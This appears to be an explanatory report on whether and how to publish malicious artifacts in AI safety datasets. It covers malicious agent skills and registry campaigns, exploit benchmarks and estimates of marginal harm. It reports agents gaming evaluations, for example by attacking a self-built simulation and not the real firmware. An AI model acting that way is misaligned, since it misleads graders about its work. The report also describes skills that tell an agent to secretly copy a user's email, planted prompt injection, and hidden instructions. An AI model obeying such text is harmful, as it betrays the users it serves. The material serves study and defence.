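# Publishing Working Malicious Artifacts in AI Safety Datasets

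## What are working malicious artifacts, and why do safety datasets contain them?

A working malicious artifact is a file, program, prompt or instruction that produces a harmful effect when someone runs it or gives it to a suitable system. AI safety researchers collect these artifacts to measure what AI models can do, check whether defences catch attacks, and test whether models refuse harmful requests. Publishing the collections is risky because attackers can often use the artifacts too.

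Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one such collection for *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026, they copied 98,380 "agent skills" from two public registries and looked for the malicious ones. An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out tasks by reading files, running commands and using online services. A skill is a folder that extends what the agent can do. It contains a text file, SKILL.md, that explains in ordinary language how to do some job, and often a few scripts for the agent to run. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI accept skills in this form. An installed skill usually has all the permissions its user has, and neither registry vetted the skills it listed.

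Liu and colleagues first scanned every skill for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran these in isolated containers baited with fake passwords and keys, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers reviewed each of those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent of all the skills scanned. They had to run the candidates because suspicious code is often innocent. Any skill that connects to an online account has to read an access key, so only seeing the key sent to a stranger shows that the skill is malicious. The true number is at least 157 and possibly much higher. When the researchers rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates, 93 percent contained triggers that had not fired within the 60-second test.

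A malicious skill can harm its user through its code or through its written instructions to the agent. One skill in the collection looked like a calculator but contained a script that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. Another, for handling email, contained plain-English instructions for the agent to copy every message to an attacker and keep quiet about it. The first kind was more common: 110 of the 157 skills fetched and ran outside code but contained no attempt to override the agent's instructions, while 16 contained such an attempt but did not fetch and run outside code. Even so, 84 percent of the individual problems that the researchers labelled were in the SKILL.md text, and under 9 percent were in scripts.

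### The ClawHub campaign

Those two registries did not include ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent first released in November 2025. ClawHub grew from fewer than 2,000 skills in January 2026 to about 50,000 in April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). In March, the networking company Cisco wrote that a campaign named ClawHavoc had planted over 800 malicious skills there, "roughly 20 percent of the entire registry". Researchers have since repeated the figure, including Ou, Deng and colleagues in *SKILLLITE* (2026).

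Cisco gave no source. The primary report is Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious Clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026). Koi, a security company, checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them from a single campaign. By 16 February it had found 824 among more than 10,700, so the malicious share had dropped from 12 percent to under 8. Cisco's count fits Koi's, but its percentage does not. A likely explanation is that someone divided the later count by an earlier size of the registry. ClawHub had hosted about 4,000 skills by 3 February, and 824 is about a fifth of that.

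A skill posed as a useful tool, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a video summariser, and its documentation listed a "prerequisite" to install first, which was malware. This method didn't require a flaw in anyone's software. On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent by the month to steal saved passwords, browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

Other counts from the same weeks differ widely, mostly because the companies counted different things. Snyk's *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious skills among 3,984, and 534 with at least one problem rated critical, but the researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* counts every malicious skill that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including those already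 removed, for a total of at least 1,184. Bitdefender's estimate of 17 percent is harder to use because, according to SecurityBrief UK, the company did not disclose how many skills it had analysed. All these firms sell security products. Koi's early figure of 12 percent still seems the best available for ClawHub at its worst, since Koi examined the whole registry and published its list.

Many of these skills come from a small number of publishers, though. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, traced 314 malicious skills to one ClawHub account, and these probably overlap with Koi's. One publisher accounts for 85 of the 157 in Liu and colleagues' collection. A dataset of several hundred malicious skills may therefore contain only a few distinct attacks.

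ClawHub began screening uploads after the February reports, and the problem shrank but did not disappear. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills still available for download, which OpenClaw then deleted. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a family of skills with 1.7 million downloads. Downloads are a poor measure of victims because, according to Tencent, researchers at Silverfort found in March that anyone could inflate ClawHub's counter. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a new count by the security company Acronis.

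### Kinds of artifact

Skills are a recent kind of malicious artifact. The oldest kind is the exploit, which is code or input that turns a software flaw into a concrete attack, such as running unauthorised commands. A proof of vulnerability only triggers the flaw. For example, if a program crashes whenever it opens a file with a very long name, a long name that causes the crash is a proof of vulnerability. An exploit would be a name crafted so that the program runs the attacker's commands instead of crashing. How hard it is to turn a proof of vulnerability into an exploit depends on the flaw. With some memory errors, this step is most of the work. But if a program passes user input straight to the command line, anyone who can trigger the flaw can already attack.

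Malicious packages and skills skip this stage because the victim installs them. A package is a bundle of reusable code from a public registry such as npm or PyPI, and criminals have long uploaded harmful packages with names similar to those of popular ones. Skills can also carry attacks written in natural language, because an agent treats a skill's documentation as instructions.

Attackers can also plant instructions in content that an agent will read later, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an attacker who posts a message on a public forum. When a legitimate skill fetches the page, the agent may mistake the planted text for a command from its user, even though nobody has tampered with the skill itself. The researchers found that 17.7 percent of ClawHub skills fetch outside content of this sort, most of them for ordinary reasons.

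A jailbreak prompt is text that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Many are templates into which a user can insert any number of requests, so one published template can be more useful to someone who finds it than one published harmful answer.

Question-and-answer sets on hazardous topics fit the definition least well. They test whether a model knows things that would, for instance, help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They are not run on a computer, and they cause harm only if a person learns something from them and acts on it. The answers are more sensitive than the questions, though they may add very little when the material is already widely taught.

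Whether an artifact works depends on its target. A software update can make an exploit useless, and retraining a model can do the same to a jailbreak. Some skills fetch their harmful part from an attacker's server and stop working when that server goes offline. Tencent's researchers found one whose server no longer responded, and had to build a stand-in before they could demonstrate the attack.

### Descriptions, requests, artifacts and records

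Safety datasets mix artifacts with material that sounds equally alarming but carries different risks. For example, a sentence reporting that the email skill secretly copies messages to an attacker is a description, which gives readers the idea but leaves them to build a working version. That takes a lot of work for most exploits, but not for a skill written in plain English. Liu and colleagues put the effort closer to writing a phishing email than to writing an exploit.

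Asking a model to write such a skill is a harmful request. It matters because of the answer a capable model might give, since the request itself contains no attack and many people could think of it unaided. The skill file is the working artifact, and anyone who can copy a folder can use it.

A record of a successful attack might be the log of an agent that installed the skill and sent the messages. It shows which system the attack worked on, usually includes the artifact, and can expose a victim's private data. In jailbreak tests, the record also includes the model's harmful answer, which can be more dangerous than the prompt that produced it. Publishing a dataset of requests with successful answers can therefore be much riskier than publishing the requests alone.

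### What researchers use them for

The first use is measuring dangerous capability. To test whether a model can attack software, evaluators give it a flawed program in an isolated environment and check whether it produces a working exploit. They often keep a proof of vulnerability to confirm that the flaw is real, and sometimes a reference exploit to show that the task is solvable. Tests of hazardous knowledge use questions and an answer key instead. An outsider could misuse the same proofs, exploits and answer keys that make grading reliable.

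Detectors need malicious examples too, both for training and for testing. They also need harmless ones, because a scanner that flags everything is useless even though it catches every attack. Among the skills flagged by the best method that only read the files, Liu and colleagues found that at most 1.1 percent were truly malicious, so they wanted a set of cases confirmed by running them. Ou and colleagues later used that set and two others to test SkillLite, a detector they built around language models small enough to run on a company's own machines. The test required actual skills, and the three datasets together held nearly 7,000 malicious ones and about 5,900 harmless ones. SkillLite caught 96 percent of the malicious skills in one dataset, 87 percent in another, and 74 percent of those that Liu and colleagues had gathered from the registries, with false alarms on about 5 percent of the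 harmless skills each time.

Refusal tests measure how often a model complies with requests it should decline. The simplest version needs only a list of harmful requests. A harder version wraps the same requests in jailbreak prompts, because a model that refuses a blunt request may comply when the request is disguised. Developers test agents similarly, by planting instructions in a web page or document and seeing whether the agent follows them.

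### Forms of release

Researchers who hold such material can release it in several ways, listed here from the most open to the least.

- Full publication puts the working artifact where anyone can download it.
- Redacted or disarmed copies are also open to everyone, but incomplete. Redaction cuts out a sensitive part, such as the address of an attacker's server. Disarming alters a malicious file so that it no longer runs but researchers can still study it.
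- In a gated release, people get the complete artifact after accepting terms or after someone approves their request. The checks range from a tick-box to a review of the applicant's institution and purpose.
- Held-out testing keeps the items with the evaluator. Outsiders submit a model or a detector and get back a score.
- Withholding means that the material stays with the team, which publishes at most its methods and overall statistics.

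The forms are ordered by how many people can get something, which can differ from how much each person gets. An approved applicant for a gated dataset may receive live malware, while the public gets a disarmed copy of the same file. Teams also combine the forms. Liu and colleagues released their labels and detection code openly, gated the full samples, and withheld decoded payloads.

Realistic material makes a test or detector more trustworthy, and open access lets other researchers check the results and build on them. But realism and openness also make misuse easier. Each form of release gives up some of these benefits to limit misuse.

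## What does a test lose when its attacks are softened or invented?

A test has ecological validity to the extent that its results hold in real conditions. For example, a detector that catches every attack its developers wrote may still miss the ones that criminals write. Safety tests can lose ecological validity when they include attacks that are worded as no attacker would word them, or that do nothing when run. They can also lose it by replacing a complicated target with a simple one, or by switching off defences that a real target would have.

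How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants to claim. A test with all defences off can show which of two models is better at attacking software, but not how often either would break into a well-protected computer.

### Artificial wording

AdvBench and HarmBench are widely used lists of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. Many of their prompts state the criminal aim outright with alarming words such as "steal", or add that the user wants to do it "without getting caught". People with bad intentions rarely write like this, since even careless ones know that it invites a refusal.

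The prompts also repeat one another. In AdvBench, over 70 percent of them score above 0.9 for similarity to another prompt, and more than 11 percent score above 0.99, which makes them near-copies. A same-sized sample from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, contained far fewer close matches. A list of several hundred prompts may therefore contain many fewer distinct requests, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

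Models refused far less often after researchers rewrote the requests to remove the cues, although the rewriting also changed other things. High refusal rates on these lists are therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse a real criminal. Low rates are more informative, because a model that complies with a blunt request would probably comply with a subtle one.

Blunt requests are nearly harmless to publish, but a realistic request that gets past a model's refusals is a jailbreak prompt. Making a refusal test more valid therefore usually means adding working artifacts to it.

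### Attacks that do not run

Invented attacks can look right and still do nothing. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with agent skills. They had a language model write malicious skills by inserting known malicious code, or text that manipulates agents, into the outline of a harmless skill. They installed each skill in an isolated container, asked a coding agent to do the skill's advertised job, and recorded which files, programs and network addresses the agent used. When a skill failed, the language model received a report on what went wrong and tried again, up to three times.

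Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 eventually passed the check and 543 never did. Without it, those 543 would have entered the dataset as attacks, and detectors would have lost marks for clearing skills that did no harm.

Attacks written as code passed most often, 94.5 percent of the time. Attacks written as instructions to the agent passed 75.8 percent of the time, and only 62.5 percent when the instructions were hidden, for instance in comments or invisible characters. Code does the same thing whenever it runs, but an instruction has no effect unless the agent follows it.

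The 75.8 percent figure probably overstates how many instruction attacks succeeded. These attacks often leave no trace in the system, so a second language model read the agent's replies and judged whether the attack had been triggered. This model passed a skill if the agent obeyed the planted instruction, but also if the agent noticed the instruction and refused.

### Wild and invented skills

A test can instead use real malicious skills that criminals uploaded to a marketplace (often called "wild" samples), but these aren't varied. Guo and colleagues also collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Two accounts had published 81 percent of them, and 86 percent relied on a fake prerequisite, the same trick used in the ClawHavoc campaign.

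This lack of variety can badly distort a test. Guo and colleagues ran 12 configurations of skill detectors on the wild skills, the generated ones and 4,000 popular harmless skills. VirusTotal caught 88 percent of the wild skills but only 22 percent of all the malicious skills in the benchmark. It did well on the wild set because it recognised the malware that most of those skills installed. It caught 9 percent of the 33 wild skills that stole credentials by other means.

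VirusTotal ranked among the best detectors on the wild set, but the version of Sentry's scanner that uses a language model did best on the full benchmark. That version caught 98 percent of the malicious skills but raised false alarms on 937 of the 4,000 harmless ones, compared with 4 for VirusTotal.

The wild set was also smaller than it looked. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates from the 703 skills, which left 193, then read those and judged 148 malicious. They also reviewed the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed, and judged 95 malicious, 34 harmless, and the rest risky or of uncertain intent. The two groups disagree partly because Yang and colleagues called a skill malicious only if it showed an intention to harm the user.

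They then tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets, two of them wild and five invented. The table shows the percentage of malicious skills each detector caught in four of these datasets, and its false alarms across all seven. OASB is an invented set whose attacks are mostly in plain language. The name in brackets is the language model the detector used.

| Detector | Wild: Liu and colleagues (95 skills) | Wild: MalSkillBench (148) | Invented: MalSkillBench (150) | Invented: OASB (93) | False alarms (591 harmless skills) |
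|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter (Qwen3.6) | 87 | 95 | 89 | 96 | 6 |
| skill-scanner (Qwen3.6) | 92 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 18 |
| skillspector (Qwen3.6) | 48 | 46 | 74 | 65 | 7 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (DeepSeek-V4) | 9 | 79 | 82 | 97 | 7 |
| skillscan-security (rules only) | 99 | 93 | 75 | 54 | 50 |
| ClawHub-Mod (rules only) | 0 | 41 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Invented attacks are easier to catch than wild ones for only some detectors. AI-Infra-Guard caught between 82 and 97 percent of each invented set but only 9 of the 95 wild skills from Liu and colleagues. skillscan-security shows the opposite pattern, and the best two detectors hardly differ between wild and invented skills. Results also differ between the two wild sets. ClawHub-Mod, ClawHub's own rule-based scanner, caught 41 percent of the wild skills in MalSkillBench, which come from ClawHub, and none of those from the registries Liu and colleagues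 searched.

Across all their tests, Yang and colleagues found that scores on wild skills tended to be lower and more varied. Single results need some caution, though, because when they ran AI-Infra-Guard three times with Qwen3.6, its verdict changed for 64 percent of the skills from Liu and colleagues' collection.

Detectors may miss some malicious skills because the stored samples are incomplete. In 92 cases, skill-vetter detected malicious instructions but passed the skill because its files contained no code to carry them out. Some of these skills told the user to run a script hosted elsewhere, which skill-vetter couldn't inspect because the researchers had switched off web access. A collection that holds only the skill, and not what the skill downloads, may therefore understate how well some detectors would work on a live marketplace.

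Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, tested the same detector first on invented attacks and then on skills from live marketplaces. A small language model reads the whole skill, and the detector selects the five passages that the model attends to most as instructions. A larger model then judges only those passages, which takes much less computation than reading the whole skill. In a test set of 141 skills, 21 of which contained planted attacks, the detector caught 11 of the 21 and raised no false alarms.

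The researchers then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. Two reviewers checked 359 flagged by the detector or by a slower version that read each skill in full. They agreed that 131 were malicious, 80 were attack tools of the kind security professionals use, and 27 were false alarms. They could not agree on the other 121. Etteib and colleagues report that 83 percent of the flags were correct, leaving out the attack tools and the disputed cases. If the disputed cases are included, the figure could be anywhere from 47 to 90 percent.

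Etteib and colleagues conclude that invented benchmarks understate how hard it is to detect malicious skills found in the wild. Their results support this for false alarms, which rose from none on the invented benchmark to at least 27 in the wild. The results provide little evidence about missed attacks, because nobody reviewed the skills the detector hadn't flagged, and it had already missed almost half of the invented attacks.

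Detectors can also learn to recognise a dataset instead of an attack. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 9,740 skills from public collections and trained simple detectors on the words in them. The best detector wrongly flagged 9 percent of harmless skills when the training and test skills came from the same collections, but 62 percent when the test skills came from collections left out of training. It still caught 96 percent of the malicious skills in those new collections, but mainly because it flagged most skills of any kind. Keeping near-copies out of the test set made much less difference than holding out whole collections.

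For both harmless and malicious skills, the number of independent sources a test draws on seems to matter at least as much as whether the skills were found in the wild or invented.

### Real flaws and simplified targets

Tests of hacking ability can use real vulnerabilities and still simplify the task. CyberGym contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, all taken from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. In the standard version of the test, an agent receives a description of the flaw and the vulnerable source code, and has to write a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers the flaw. The agent passes if this input crashes the old version of the software but not the fixed one.

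This is cheap to check, and nobody has to handle an exploit, but the test stops at the crash.

Under the scoring rule, a model can also pass a task by triggering the wrong flaw. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined a full run by the model GLM-5.3, which passed 1,286 tasks, or 85.3 percent. They judged that 89 of these passes had triggered a different flaw than the intended one, and that the evidence for another 10 was insufficient. Without these 99 passes, the score falls to 78.8 percent.

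One task involved HarfBuzz, a library that lays out text. The intended flaw was in the code that reads one kind of font table, but the model's input crashed a different part of the font reader. The input passed because the fixed version happened to repair both flaws. Ding and Wu also found 205 tasks in which the fixed version still contained a flaw matching the description, so a correct answer could crash both versions and fail. They relied largely on language models for these judgements and say the verdicts on individual answers still need independent checking.

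An error of about six points may not matter much for a broad measure of skill, since an agent that finds a different real flaw still shows skill. It matters more when testing whether the agent can reproduce a particular flaw.

Agents can also simplify the target themselves. *ReproBench* (2026) asked five models to reproduce from scratch each of 30 known vulnerabilities in firmware, the software built into devices. In 45.3 percent of runs, the agent built a simulation of the flaw and attacked that without running the real firmware. A grader who looked only for a successful attack could have counted these runs as passes. *ReproBench* therefore recommends keeping full records and requiring proof that the agent attacked the real software.

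### Defences on and off

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can go beyond crashing a program and write an exploit that runs unauthorised code. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and a proof of vulnerability to turn into the exploit. The 898 tasks are based on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome and similar browsers) and 193 in the Linux kernel.

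Each target contains a secret value that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. An agent that submits the right value must have broken in. A language model then reads the record of the run to check whether the agent used the intended flaw. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, obtained the secret in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120. Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, obtained it in 226 and used the intended flaw in 157.

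Those scores of 157 and 120 were the highest in the results published in May 2026, for which each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task. The targets' standard defences were off, including memory randomisation, which keeps an attacker from predicting where a program's code and data are, and a sandbox that limits what a compromised part of V8 can reach. Wang and colleagues re-ran the solved tasks with the defences on. Mythos Preview solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21. GPT-5.4 fell from 54 to 3, and the other four models, which had solved between 4 and 15 each, solved none.

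Anyone who saw only the results with defences off would greatly overestimate what these models could do to a protected system. With defences on, the two best models solved about 5 and 2 percent of all the tasks, assuming they would also have failed the tasks they couldn't solve with defences off. Some of the drop is probably chance, because a model won't always repeat a success even under the same conditions.

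The defences also changed how the two leading models compared. With V8, Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 successes and GPT-5.5 only 3 of 27. With the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 kept 8 of 22 and Mythos Preview 3 of 12.

But the easier setting is still useful. If the researchers had tested only with defences on, four of the seven models would have scored zero, and nobody could have told which of them were close to succeeding. A test with defences off may be better for early warning of growing ability, though researchers need defences on to estimate present danger.

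The models were also tested without the filters that normally block such work, which OpenAI and Anthropic remove for approved security researchers. With OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before it could use any tool in 88 percent of cases, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. The main results therefore describe what the models could do without these filters, which is more than an ordinary customer could have got from them.

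Other simplifications remain even with every defence on. The V8 tasks use the engine without the rest of the browser, and there are no tasks for Windows, iOS or Android. The two-hour limit, however, makes the models look weaker than they are. When Mythos Preview had six hours per task, it was still solving more tasks well after the second hour.

Scores have risen since May. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a survey from August, lists the best results published by then. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a given flaw. On ExploitGym, which tests whether it can exploit one, the model scored 25 percent with two hours per task and 35 percent with six.

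A test that stops at the crash can therefore hide differences between the strongest models. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Newer, harder tests, including ExploitGym, showed the gap.

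### Measuring exploitation without an exploit

ExploitGym is also the best evidence that a test can leave out the most dangerous material and lose very little. Some of its kernel tasks come from kernelCTF, a Google programme whose entries include complete exploits and explanations of how they work. Wang and colleagues cut each exploit down to a minimal input that triggers the flaw, and removed attack details from the description.

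The tasks still measure exploitation because the grader uses the secret value to check whether an attack worked, so it doesn't need a reference exploit. Removing the exploit makes this test more valid, since an agent given a complete one could just run it. It also reduces contamination, because a model is less likely to have seen a full solution during training.

Nobody knows the highest possible score on ExploitGym, because it doesn't have a reference exploit for every task and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit. Models solved 239 different tasks across all the runs in the study, including the longer ones, so at least that many are possible. A score of 35 percent could be close to the maximum or far from it. This makes it difficult to tell how much room is left for improvement, but it barely affects comparisons between models on the same tasks.

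Without a reference exploit, it is also harder to check that an agent used the intended flaw. The researchers used two language models as judges. On 58 successful runs, one agreed with human experts every time and the other agreed on 56.

A minimal version that triggers a flaw offers protection only when an attack requires more than the trigger. The researchers left out some programs that run scripts and already give those scripts access to files or system commands, because an attacker would not need to exploit a memory error there.

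Some tests supply even less. FrontierCyber, from the security company Irregular, gives models a goal on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no prescribed route. Some tasks require the model to find a new vulnerability. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "elite" category. A test like this can start without any exploits, but a successful run may produce one for a flaw that nobody has fixed, which can make the test's records more dangerous than the test itself.

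### Which purposes need a live artifact?

To measure whether a model can exploit software, an evaluator usually needs only a real flaw, a way to trigger it and a protected secret. If the evaluator also has a finished exploit, it can stay private.

Someone has to run each suspicious skill to label it, but only once. Later users can often rely on the label and a record of the run, if they trust the people who made them.

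Detectors that only read files need the complete text and code, but nothing has to run, so researchers have room to disarm conventional malware before testing with it. A skill written in plain English is much harder to disarm, because the sentences the detector has to recognise are the attack. Researchers could replace the attacker's web address with a dead one, but this would remove a clue that some detectors depend on.

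Testing a detector that runs a skill and watches what happens requires working attacks, as does testing whether an agent obeys planted instructions. The resulting harm can still be fake, as it was with Liu and colleagues' bait. An agent that sends a false password to a researcher's server fails the test just as clearly as one that sends a real password to a thief.

Whether a refusal test needs working attacks depends on what it is meant to show. Blunt requests are enough to find a model that will help anyone who asks. But to show that a model resists people trying to get around its refusals, testers need prompts that work on at least some current models.

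Checking other people's results requires the most complete material. Yang and colleagues needed the files themselves, not summary statistics, to discover that 703 skills were really 193 and to dispute dozens of labels in another collection. They got the 157 skills directly from the researchers who had collected them, so they did not need a public download.

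## How much harm does publishing an artifact add?

The marginal harm of a publication is the harm that happens because of it and would not have happened otherwise. Suppose a criminal attacks a company with an exploit from a research dataset, but would have bought an equally good one if the dataset had not existed. The attack does real damage, but the dataset's marginal harm is zero. Publication can also prevent attacks, because defenders use the same material to find and block them. A simple formula covers both effects:

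Marginal harm = (extra attempts × chance of success × damage per successful attack) − damage prevented

Extra attempts are the attacks that people try only because of the publication. Multiplying them by the chance of success gives the number of additional successful attacks. The damage prevented is what defenders avoid because they had the material. If it exceeds the damage from the additional attacks, publishing did more good than harm.

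A published artifact can also improve attacks that would have happened anyway, for example by replacing a homemade exploit that often fails. The extra successes count as marginal harm. But attackers have limited time, and if one drops another attack to try the published artifact, the marginal harm is only the difference in damage between the two attacks.

### Three invented examples

All the numbers in this table are invented. They cover the first year after publication.

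| | Exploit for a long-patched flaw | Exploit for a flaw with many unpatched users | Jailbreak prompt for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts | 2,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 5% | 60% |
| Extra successful attacks | 2 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Damage per successful attack | $5,000 | $5,000 | $100 |
| Added damage | $10,000 | $5,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Damage prevented | $15,000 | $1,500,000 | $100,000 |
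| Marginal harm | −$5,000 | $3,500,000 | $500,000 |

The flaw was patched long ago and almost everyone has installed the fix, so the exploit nearly always fails. Even a little help to defenders outweighs two successful attacks.

When many users haven't installed the patch, the same kind of exploit does far more damage, so defenders would have to prevent 1,000 attacks instead of 300 for publication to break even. If the researchers waited until 90 percent of vulnerable users had updated, the chance of success would fall to 0.5 percent and the added damage to $500,000, though defenders would also have less damage left to prevent.

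The developer of a hosted model can block a jailbreak prompt within days. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can recall or retrain the copies people already have. The prompt will keep working on those copies for as long as people use them, so the harm can recur every year. Defenders benefit mostly from testing later models against the prompt.

The average of $100 is also misleading, because most people who use a jailbreak prompt do little or no damage with it. If one of the 6,000 successes caused $10 million of damage, the marginal harm would rise from $500,000 to $10.5 million. For prompts that unlock dangerous knowledge, the marginal harm may depend almost entirely on rare events whose probability nobody can estimate well.

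The best evidence is about conventional exploits. None of the studies below measured attacks that used material from an AI safety dataset, so applying their results to malicious skills or jailbreak prompts takes some guesswork.

### Public exploits and real attacks

Few software flaws get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 75,807 flaws from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known flaws, and found that only about 4 percent had public exploit code within a year. When code did appear, the median delay was two days, although some very late exploits raised the mean to 91 days. Many exploits therefore come out while users are still updating. Of 11,079 public exploits that Unit 42 matched to catalogued flaws, 14 percent appeared before the patch and half within a month after it.

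Attackers favour flaws that have public exploit code. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) combined data from nearly 500 organisations with attack records from the security company Fortinet and other sources. Among flaws published from 2017 to 2020, 6.5 percent had public exploit code, 3.7 percent showed signs of real attacks, and 1.3 percent had both. So attackers used about 20 percent of the flaws with public code and under 3 percent of the rest.

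This also means that nearly two thirds of the flaws attackers used had no public exploit. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) found almost the same share in different records. Of 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation, 64 percent had no dated public exploit. About a third of the flaws used in ransomware attacks in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, according to VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploited flaws.

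The Cyentia researchers also found that attacks began 98 days earlier on average when exploit code came out before the patch. Among exploited flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without it, across six times as many organisations.

These differences are large, but publication probably caused only part of them. An easily attacked flaw in popular software will attract both researchers who write exploits and criminals who would have attacked it without a published exploit. To isolate the effect of publication, someone would have to compare equally attractive flaws with and without a public exploit, and attractiveness is hard to measure.

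Published code may also make attacks easier to notice. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?*, which describes an earlier volume of the same series, suggests that code may help antivirus companies write signatures, which would let them detect attacks sooner even if the number of attacks didn't rise. The later volume is some evidence against this, since signatures arrived later for flaws whose exploits came out before the patch.

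Attack records can falsely link published exploits to attacks. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first analysis, 40 percent of the supposed attack dates were the dates on which Exploit-DB, a public archive, had published an exploit. After they corrected this, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. Anyone who had used the uncorrected data to study whether exploits lead to attacks would often have counted the publication of an exploit as an attack too. Even in the final data, 64 percent of the attack dates are the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be years after the first attack, so it is often impossible to tell whether the exploit or the attack came first.

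The harm also depends heavily on the form in which an exploit is available. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compared several lists of flaws with Symantec's records of real attacks. Inclusion in an exploit kit, a package of ready-made attacks sold to criminals, predicted whether a flaw was attacked much better than inclusion in Exploit-DB, which was a poor predictor. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) reports a similar pattern within a criminal market. Exploits were more likely to appear in real attacks if their package attracted more activity, with the odds tripling for each unit increase in the logarithm of activity. Convenience seems to matter a lot, though sellers also choose exploits they expect customers to want.

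The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) also doesn't show whether publishing exploit code leads to more attacks. Every day, it estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each catalogued flaw in the next 30 days, based partly on whether exploit code exists. These estimates help companies decide what to patch first, but they would be just as accurate if public code caused no attacks and was simply more common for flaws that attackers would have exploited anyway.

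EPSS data show that flaws "exploited in the wild" vary widely in how many organisations they reach. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all exploited flaws never appeared in more than 0.02 percent of organisations, and fewer than 5 percent reached more than 10 percent of organisations. A few flaws probably account for most of the damage, so the average effect of publishing an exploit is a poor guide to the effect of publishing a particular one.

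### Earlier attacks or more attacks?

Publication could bring forward attacks that were coming anyway, or it could add new ones. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) came closest to separating these possibilities. It compared flaws that the finder announced to everyone at once with flaws that the finder first reported privately, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms.

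Announcing a flaw immediately made attacks start sooner and reach more of the firms. The total number of attacks was about the same, because they also ended sooner. The two researchers explained in LSE Business Review that attackers give up on a flaw once it stops working, so an earlier end suggests that defenders also reacted faster.

The same number of attacks can do more damage if they come earlier, when fewer users have updated. In the formula, this raises the chance of success. The effect was also stronger when many flaws came out at once and security staff were busy. But Mitra and Ransbotham compared ways of announcing a flaw, not flaws with and without published exploit code.

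The same problem affects an often-cited result on zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before the public knows about them. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) identified 18 of these, which attackers had used in secret for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's summary. News of the flaw, the patch and any published exploit could all have contributed to the rise.

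Attempts are also much more common than successes. For *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) recorded two years of traffic to their own cloud servers, running about 300 at a time with changing addresses. They saw attacks on 63 flaws and estimated that existing detection rules would have stopped 95 percent of the traffic. That estimate assumes every system installs new rules automatically, and many don't. Still, a hundredfold rise in attempts against well-defended systems may do less damage than a small rise against neglected ones.

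### More public exploits without more attacks

Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides another kind of test. Launched in April 2026, it gave a group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese firms, which had no access, and with 26 other large firms that were outside the programme at first.

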